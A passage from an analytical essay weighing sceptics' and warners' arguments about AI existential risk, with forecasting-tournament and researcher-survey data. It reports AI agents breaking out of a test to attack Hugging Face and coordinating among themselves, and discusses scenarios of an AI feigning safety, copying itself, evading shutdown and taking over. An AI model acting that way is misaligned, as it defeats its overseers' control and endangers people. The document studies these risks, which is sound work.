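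The contradiction about people looked stronger in 2018 than it does now. IT之家 reports that Pinker did not expect AI companies to release their products so recklessly, and that he finds it ironic that so many of the people driving the race came from the group that had always warned about it. If he was wrong about the companies, he can't rely so heavily on engineers' good sense. The contradiction was never really there, because clever people take risks when they are in a hurry, even risks they would condemn in a rival.

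The contradiction disappears if the machine understands its instructions perfectly well but does something else. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that the attack was not part of their task but lacked a sufficient reason to care.

Pinker's alternative to doom scenarios is careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, clear responsibility and human control. The Korea Times' October editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) applies this approach to the year's incidents. It attributes them less to mysterious new abilities than to flaws in engineering and oversight, which companies can reduce with known methods such as properly sealed test environments and constant monitoring. It also notes that the AI-assisted break-ins of recent months used traditional hacking techniques, only faster or more skilfully.

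That is a fair description of what went wrong, and a reason not to treat the incidents as a preview of civilisation's end. But the remedy was also well known in July, and one of the richest AI companies in the world had not applied it. A familiar mistake can still cause a disaster. Alexander also wants more safety research, along with an international agreement to slow down so that the research has time to work. The two men therefore disagree less about what engineers should do than about whether they will finish in time.

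In November, Pinker criticised the doom scenarios themselves. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In that ending, an AI pretends to be safe, cures most diseases and abolishes poverty. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker remarks that this is more than a thought experiment for Alexander, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

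In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on Tyler Cowen's blog, Pinker had already complained about people who begin with a couple of assumptions and then throw in "one dubious assumption after another". Cowen added that his own view was "not far from" Pinker's. The complaint is correct about *AI 2027* as a script, because each extra detail makes a story more vivid and less probable. The chance of bioweapons followed by drones in 2030 must be far lower than the chance of extinction by AI by any route at any time. Readers who find the danger more believable after reading the story have made a mistake. However, Alexander's odds are for extinction by any route, so an unlikely script is no argument against them.

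The date in the title also causes confusion. Pinker noted in late November that 2027 was only about six weeks away, though he added that it was the authors' single most likely year when they published and that their median dates were somewhat later. In a forecast with a long tail, 2027 can be more likely than any other single year even though most of the probability falls after it. In the story, 2027 is also the year AI overtakes people, and the killing comes about three years later.

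### AI as a normal technology

The most developed alternative to the warners' view comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades and stayed under human control. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough, not because they think it is unimportant.

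The essay separates several steps that people tend to run together:

1. **Invention.** Researchers find a new method, such as the large language model.
2. **Innovation.** Companies turn the method into products that do a particular job.
3. **Adoption.** A person or firm decides to use the product.
4. **Diffusion.** Use spreads through society, often after firms have reorganised and governments have changed the law.

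Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every step has a speed limit. Turning an invention into a product is slow, they say, because many skills can be learned only in the real world, where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to beat anyone at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but they took more than twenty years because nobody could let half-trained cars crash over and over.

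Safety concerns slow adoption too. The two researchers once listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individual people will do, in fields such as criminal justice and child protection. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques. Organisations have reason to be wary of anything newer. A tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use when the doctor hasn't yet noticed that anything is wrong.

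Diffusion is slower still. Electricity made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers before it was much use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

If most of AI's benefits and harms come from its use, then sudden progress in the laboratory doesn't produce a sudden catastrophe, people have time to react, and control becomes easier. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. People who warn of catastrophe expect a highly capable system to acquire power, so they hope to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from getting that power. They list methods engineers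 already use elsewhere: giving a program access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, building in circuit breakers that stop it when it passes a set limit, and using simple, reliable systems to monitor complicated ones.

They also think that carelessness often costs companies money. Waymo was the most cautious self-driving car firm and did best. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Where carelessness doesn't cost companies money, regulators can make it expensive, as they did with steamboats, meatpacking and mines.

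#### How the argument has aged

Parts of this case rested on what AI could do in early 2025 and are now weaker. The essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but agents have since become far more capable at it.

Unlike most contributions to this debate, the essay also made a prediction that people can check. It said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. But when Metaculus compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on questions from that summer, the result was a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The prediction still holds, but only narrowly, and the professionals had been far ahead a year or so earlier.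 The essay also predicted that AI won't be much better than people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That prediction matters more for safety and is harder to test.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to the essay, the AI Futures Project argued that individuals don't wait for their institutions before using AI. Doctors and lawyers, for example, began consulting chatbots on their own initiative, long before any hospital or court had finished deciding whether they should. A deeper objection follows from *AI 2027*. The dangerous step in that scenario happens inside a single AI company, when its models take over the work of designing better models. The company develops the models and is the first to use them, so the slow spread of AI through hospitals and factories gives no protection. METR's finding that AI probably explains most of the recent speed-up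 in research at Anthropic suggests that this feedback loop has at least begun.

The Hugging Face attack counts against the essay in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it, but those agents broke out during a test, before anyone had deployed them. The essay also leaves out military AI, reasonably, because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment, but this is a large omission when the question is whether AI could take over by force.

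Even so, the replies don't refute the central argument. An AI that had redesigned itself in a data centre would still need chips, electricity and some way to act on the world, and most of the world's machinery doesn't run on AI yet. The essay is most convincing against the idea that a laboratory breakthrough would be followed by the end of civilisation within months, and least convincing as reassurance that nothing dangerous can happen inside the laboratory. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025, members of the two camps agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built a much stronger kind of general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon. They still disagree, mainly about whether such a system is coming.

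### Many small steps and many owners

The economist Robin Hanson has argued against the idea of a sudden takeover since 2008, when he debated it at length with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Hanson replied that innovation rarely works that way. Most progress comes from many small improvements, made by different people in different places, who copy, buy and steal from one another. No firm or country has ever gained a lead so large that it could ignore the rest of the world.

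Hanson thinks that machines might one day make the world economy double every month or so, but he claims the gains will be spread among many competitors, so that no single system gets far enough ahead to conquer the rest.

In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), Hanson lists what the takeover story requires. An AI must find a way of improving itself that is far more powerful than anything its rivals have, and its owners must fail to notice. It must change from a tool into an agent with its own plans, and those plans must be murderous. He finds each step unlikely, and the combination much more so. But the probabilities can't simply be multiplied as if the steps were independent, because an AI that had already deceived its owners would be much more likely to have plans they wouldn't like.

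Hanson also argues that shared laws could protect human property from AI systems. Retired people own a large share of the world's wealth and couldn't defend it if the young decided to take it. The young mostly don't try, because the laws that protect pensioners' savings also protect their own. If AI systems trade with one another and with people under the same laws, they may have a similar reason to leave human property alone, whatever they think of human beings.

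The evidence on competition largely supports Hanson so far, since no single system has pulled far ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI have been taking the lead from each other every few months, Google is close behind, and Chinese companies give away models that are not far short of the best. It is less clear whether having many systems keeps people safe. The agents in the Hugging Face attack found one another and divided up the labour. They all came from one company, so the attack isn't evidence that rival companies' systems would cooperate, but it does show that separate agents won't necessarily keep one another in check.

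The comparison with pensioners is reassuring only if AIs would have similar reasons to respect our property. Young people love their parents, expect to grow old and can't easily write a law that robs only the elderly. European settlers in North America respected one another's property while taking the land of people who had lived there for thousands of years, often in breach of signed treaties. A legal system can work well for those who run it and leave others out. Hanson's case is therefore a good answer to the prediction that a lone machine will seize the world overnight, but a much weaker one to the prediction that humans will lose control gradually, without a rebellion.

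### Could people stop it on the way?

Other sceptics say that even if superintelligence is possible and might have bad goals, people would still have plenty of chances to prevent a catastrophe. This argument has appeared mostly in interviews and opinion pieces. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) states it more carefully and then assesses it.

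Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to:

- build it;
- give up control of the energy, chips and other resources it needs;
- develop a fully automated economy, so that it could do without human workers;
- let it have access to weapons of mass destruction;
- fail to switch it off once it became a threat.

Each of these is a checkpoint at which somebody could intervene. Pinker's version, in *Enlightenment Now*, covers only the start of the list. Anyone who is afraid of an all-powerful, malevolent, tamper-proof computer has a straightforward remedy, he wrote: "don't build one." Blake Richards and three colleagues, whom Swoboda and colleagues also discuss, rely on the middle of it. They argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve people for as long as it depended on them, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce oxygen. Eric Schmidt,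 the former head of Google, relied on the end. In 2016 he asked whether people wouldn't notice that a machine was trying to exterminate them and turn it off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, though he was thinking mainly of misuse.)

Swoboda and colleagues are not convinced that any checkpoint would work once superintelligence exists. By definition, such a system would be far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, copy itself to many places and become so embedded in power grids and banks that turning it off would wreck them.

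That reply is a little too easy. If a superintelligence is defined as better than people at everything that matters, then it can overcome any obstacle by definition, which doesn't tell us how capable a real system would have to be. The evidence is also stronger for some of the necessary capabilities than for others. Recent tests leave little doubt that AI can break into a defended network, at least when no one is actively guarding it. But nobody has shown that an AI could persuade a general to hand over a missile, or keep a stolen data centre supplied with electricity while an army was trying to cut it off.

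Dependence is poor protection in the long run, however. American farms and cities relied on horses in 1915, when the country had about 26 million horses and mules. By 1960 it had about 3 million. People didn't hate horses, but tractors and trucks had replaced them, and the land that grew their feed had other uses. The argument of Richards and colleagues holds only while the economy needs people, and many companies are trying to end that need.

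The checkpoints are also less reassuring if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five, and people have a 70% chance of stopping the danger at each. If the chances are independent, all five fail only about 0.24% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of something that defeats all five at once, such as an AI that looks safe until it is too late. The chance that all five fail rises to about 10.2%, nearly all of it from the shared cause, so a sixth checkpoint of the same sort would make almost no difference. A sceptic who relies on checkpoints therefore has to show that at least some would work even if people had been deceived about the AI's intentions.

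This leaves the decision whether to build superintelligence at all, which Swoboda and colleagues consider the most promising checkpoint. This checkpoint works only if people can tell when they are about to build something dangerous, and if everyone able to build it agrees not to. Neither is guaranteed, since new abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for in 2023.

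Events in September 2026 tested this checkpoint on a small scale. Days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies and slowing development in both the United States and China. Altman and Musk quickly supported him. President Trump then rejected the idea because America might lose its lead, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*. Three fierce rivals had said they would like to slow down, which is more agreement than Swoboda and colleagues had reason to expect, but it was not enough to bring about a slowdown.

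### Is the real problem human weakness?

According to a related argument, AI is dangerous only when combined with human carelessness, greed, short-sightedness and occasional malice. We already have good reasons to correct these failings, and if we do, we will also deal with any existential risk from AI. On this view, there is little need to spend much on studying machine takeovers.

Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty, and find something important in it. Many serious risks shrink if developers check their work and regulators are competent. But they doubt that human weakness causes every risk. Several research groups might each publish something harmless that becomes dangerous only when someone combines the results. A defender could reply that failing to foresee the combination was also a weakness. By that standard, though, every accident with any technology is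 due to human weakness, and the argument is no longer useful for deciding what to do.

Studying takeovers may still be worthwhile, because people may need to think hard about the worst cases to find out which human failings matter most with AI. An airline can't correct "carelessness" in general, so it studies crashes to learn which mistakes bring down aircraft. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough in time. Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt anybody's ability to judge it.

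The arguments from checkpoints and from frailty don't depend on AI being weak, so progress since 2025 hasn't refuted them. But that progress has left people less time to use the checkpoints.

### Why don't the warners bet against the market?

Tyler Cowen proposes a different test. He asks why people who warn of catastrophe aren't making money from it, if they really believe it is likely. Fear should begin to move prices well before the end, so anyone who sees the catastrophe coming could buy put options, contracts that pay out when share prices fall. A profit would also give them some credibility early enough for it to be useful. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* calls this an understandable demand for accountability, and recalls a remark by Cowen's colleague Alex Tabarrok that a bet is "a tax on bullshit".

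The obvious difficulty is that a put option helps only if prices collapse early enough before the catastrophe for its owner to spend the money. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening over the next decade, and can pay $1 for protection that lasts the whole decade and pays $20 in a crash. If prices collapse early enough before only one catastrophe in four, the expected payment is 10% × 25% × $20, or 50 cents. Ignoring ordinary crashes, the bet loses money on average even if the person is exactly right about the danger.

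The less obvious difficulty is that most people who warn about AI expect it to be enormously profitable first. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, writes that nearly all the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety has been to buy. They told him to buy Nvidia, which paid off well, and to get a job at Anthropic for the shares, which would have paid off too. The warners believe that AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone, and the first prediction matters more to an investor.

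A simple valuation shows why. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, its payments will grow every year afterwards, and investors want a return four percentage points above that growth rate. The share is worth $1 ÷ 0.04, or $25. A 10% risk per decade that the world ends, which is about 1% a year, lowers the value to $1 ÷ 0.05, or about $20. But if AI also raises growth by one percentage point a year, the value returns to $25. Someone who believes in both the boom and the danger may therefore think today's prices are about right. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, reaches much the same result in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. His "doomer" valuation puts American shares at about 20 times their expected earnings, roughly where they already trade.

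Cowen's challenge is harder to answer if he asks about interest rates. People who expect to be dead or very rich in fifteen years have little reason to save for retirement. They should borrow and spend now, and if enough of them did, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023). Expectations of disaster and of rapid growth would both raise interest rates, so they can't cancel out as they do in share prices. Shapira seems to find the argument strong, since he calls his own segment on interest rates "Where Cowen Has Me".

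Even this shows only what investors believe, and investors have underestimated AI before, which is why people who bought Nvidia early made money. They also have no special knowledge of whether alignment will work. Insurers, who price disasters for a living, have mostly backed away from covering AI risks. The Hindustan Times article reports that a body that drafts standard policies for American insurers produced a template this year that excludes damage by generative AI from many kinds of claim, and that several large firms have asked regulators to let them exclude such risks. Insurers lack the data to set a premium. Their reluctance is a sign of uncertainty rather than doom, but it fits badly with the idea that investors and insurers have examined the danger and dismissed it.

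The bet is a fair test of people who predict an imminent crash or say that AI is a bubble, but a poor one of Hubinger or Hinton, who think that survival is by far the most likely outcome. It does expose an apparent inconsistency in anyone who is nearly certain that everyone will be dead by 2035 but still pays into a pension. Such a person should explain why, although the reason might be an employer's contribution or a cautious spouse.

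### What sceptics do fear

People can doubt that AI will end civilisation without thinking it safe. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, says that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. He puts the danger of extinction by AI on a par with that of aliens landing tomorrow, but he counts biological warfare, and possibly nuclear war, as real existential risks. This is less reassuring than he intends, because one of the main ways people expect AI to do harm is by helping someone to make a biological weapon.

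According to IT之家, Pinker takes a similar list of risks seriously: bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. The last is close to what those raising the alarm fear, though he expects much less serious consequences. GZERO Media mentions recent disclosures by Anthropic that Iran had used the company's AI to attack American ships and that China had used it to watch the Uyghurs, a persecuted minority. GZERO Media expects crises, some of them deadly, but not the end of civilisation, and recommends "anxiety and regulation—not bunkers".

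Two long-standing critics of environmental doom-mongering make the same argument in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but point out that software needn't be conscious, or even autonomous, to do terrible damage. They learned from predictions of ecological collapse to examine each supposed path to catastrophe closely. When they do, they usually find that the new risks closely resemble old ones and that the useful remedies are more modest than either side expects.

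Many of the AI researchers who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they expect it to happen, as Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* complains. Warners should take this criticism seriously. When someone pressed Coxon for details, he suggested a new virus or a hacking spree against infrastructure. A virologist or a power-grid engineer is better placed to judge whether either could kill everyone. But those specialists know about attacks by humans, and the researchers' point is that an AI attacker might be cleverer than humans, so settling the question takes both groups.

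Many sceptics want substantial policy action. The Korea Times calls on Congress to make companies disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents in confidence, clarify who pays when AI harms outsiders, and fund research on alignment and the testing of high-risk models. It welcomed as a start the voluntary promises that AI executives made at the White House in the autumn, which included outside audits and more oversight by company boards. People who raise the alarm could support all of these measures, but the two sides disagree about a halt or an enforced slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor think either would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society resilient and keep power over AI widely distributed. Those who raise the alarm might answer that distributing it also gives more people the chance to make a fatal mistake.

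The overlap became public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected to its decision that February to drop its promises to pause on its own. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Max Tegmark, a physicist and one of the best-known people warning about AI, signed it, and so did Pinker, five days before he published his long essay against predictions of doom. Pinker's positions are consistent, because someone can think an AI company is badly run and needs outside inspection without thinking that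 it will destroy civilisation.

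## How far can the probabilities be trusted?

Tegmark and Pinker could sign the same statement about Anthropic because it contained no odds. When people do estimate the danger, their answers range from a tiny fraction of 1% to 99.99%, so many of them must be badly wrong. Nobody can check these estimates directly, but researchers can check how well the same people forecast other things, and whether the better forecasters are more or less worried.

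### The 2022 tournament

The most careful attempt to compare forecasters was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 89 **superforecasters**, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other possible causes of catastrophe. (Some summaries swap the two headcounts, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI catastrophe, so there can't have been only 80.)

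Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then mixed the two groups, and each new team read another team's reasoning before making a final revision. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

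The organisers could offer prizes for accuracy only on questions whose answers would be known by 2030. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. For later dates the organisers used **reciprocal scoring**, in which each forecaster also predicts the other participants' forecasts and earns more for getting them right. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

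Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

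The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Both groups' estimates were well below Hubinger's, which is more than 10% for the next decade alone. The comparison isn't quite fair to people with a high p(doom), though, because a permanent loss of control that most people survived would not count as extinction here.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups barely changed each other's views in four months, even though they were offered money for good arguments. They suspect that people looked for confirmation of what they already believed, which is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone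 else was.

Participants offer more ordinary explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they recall slow replies, hastily written notes and teammates they knew only by anonymous usernames. One commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

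The experts were also not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. People drawn to unusual ideas might be more likely both to join a four-month tournament about the end of the world and to give it a high probability.

Sceptics can point out that the participants who were best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the top fifth of the AI experts was five people. These lower estimates would matter if skill at predicting other people's opinions carried over to predicting catastrophe, but nobody knows whether it does. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters scored better mainly because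 they were good at guessing what other superforecasters would say, perhaps because many of them already knew one another.

The wording of the question may affect the estimates more than any of this. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in a million") gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to such questions, but the organisers hadn't tested that. Even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts.

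### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the biggest surprises concern AI. These are the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
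| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each of the four tests, then multiplying the results, shows how strongly the tests favour the experts. If the tests were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1. The true figure must be much lower, though still clearly in the experts' favour, because all four results came from the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models.

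The experts did worse on climate technology. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also forecast nearly twice as much capture of carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters, whose own forecast was far too high. So the experts may have done better on AI simply because they expected more from new technology in general.

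Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Most importantly for p(doom), accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk.

Other contests have had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI tests by the widest margin. Machine learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

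People who worry about AI can still forecast its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly right. This makes it hard to dismiss such people as too excitable about technology, but it doesn't show that they are right about its effects on us.

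Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Accepting that AI was advancing faster than they had thought would therefore raise the superforecasters' estimates several times over, but much of their disagreement with the experts would remain.

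### Why they disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, with fewer people and a single topic. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism. The two groups had eight weeks to find the source of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

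The median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% at the start and 20% by the end. The sceptics' figure rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their figure, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The researchers could rule out several explanations for the disagreement. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they weren't misunderstanding each other. Both sides also expected powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by then AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the concerned group gave 88%.

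The two sides also didn't expect very different things in the next few years. The researchers looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about the long run. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

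Most of the disagreement concerned how quickly AI would take over from people and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were closer, with the concerned group seeing a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, and the sceptics a 30% chance.

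The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics mostly wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first.

It is reasonable to want such evidence, which could show the sceptics to be wrong before it is too late. The Hugging Face attack provided some of it. But an unauthorised break-in is still some way from AI copying itself and resisting shutdown, and a sceptic who expects the decisive change in 2450 need not treat the events of one week in 2026 as a sign that it is near.

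### The newest expert panel

Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can track how their views change.

In a survey from April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups expected AI to have a greater effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The superforecasters' increase was about twice as large as the experts', and they now expect slightly faster progress than the experts do. Assuming most of the panel eventually agrees that AGI exists, the median superforecaster expects that agreement by 2047 and the median expert by 2050.

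Even these forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. The panel predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. METR reported a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

The panel's latest estimates of catastrophe appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

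| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% in the bottom corner is a much milder forecast than Hubinger's, although the numbers look similar. It covers about 74 years instead of ten, assumes rapid progress and doesn't require everyone to die. Hubinger works at Anthropic and may know things that the panel doesn't, but anyone who quotes Hubinger as representative of expert opinion is exaggerating. The survey closed a month before the Hugging Face attack, so the panel may be more worried now.

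The superforecasters were the most pessimistic group about smaller disasters. They saw a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. They evidently expect a serious accident but doubt that it would lead to the end of civilisation.

These numbers are easy to misreport, and the institute did so itself. In an early survey, it asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid path, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute first presented this as the chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be slow and that 23% of the panel will misjudge it would give the same answer. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after readers objected.

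### What AI researchers tell surveys

Journalists more often quote surveys of AI researchers. The best known is run by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers that 2,778 of them gave in October 2023.

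The group asked how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without setting a deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Headlines about a 5% chance of extinction leave out disempowerment, which the question also covered.

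The answers also depended on the wording in ways that make little sense. AI Impacts asked other respondents how likely the same outcome was to happen because people could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question, even though a narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the researchers as a group had no settled view for the survey to measure.

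Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, gives the details of a later survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median probability for extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. In 2016, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the end of 2024, they had brought that date forward to 2042. But when AI Impacts asked the similar-sounding question of when machines could take over every *occupation*, the answer was 2098.

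The sample may also be biased. AI Impacts sent the later survey to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, with 1,580 of them usable. If worried people were more likely to reply, the figures are too high. Self-selection can have a large effect. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member gave a figure between 40% and 60% before anyone had spoken. But the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so their staff are probably underrepresented. If Marks is right that senior people at Anthropic are more concerned than their juniors, leaving such people out would make the figures too low.

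AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the group's methods, and the group did try to measure whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to respond. But the deeper problem is that writing papers on machine learning doesn't train anyone to forecast what societies will do, and better sampling can't fix that. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Perhaps they would worry more if they understood the arguments, or perhaps people who already worry are more likely to read about safety.

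In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. As Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, this leaves an outsider who wants to trust the experts without a consensus to follow. The survey does refute the claim that only a few cranks take the danger seriously. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. People can hold that policy preference at quite different levels of p(doom).

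### The record of the warners

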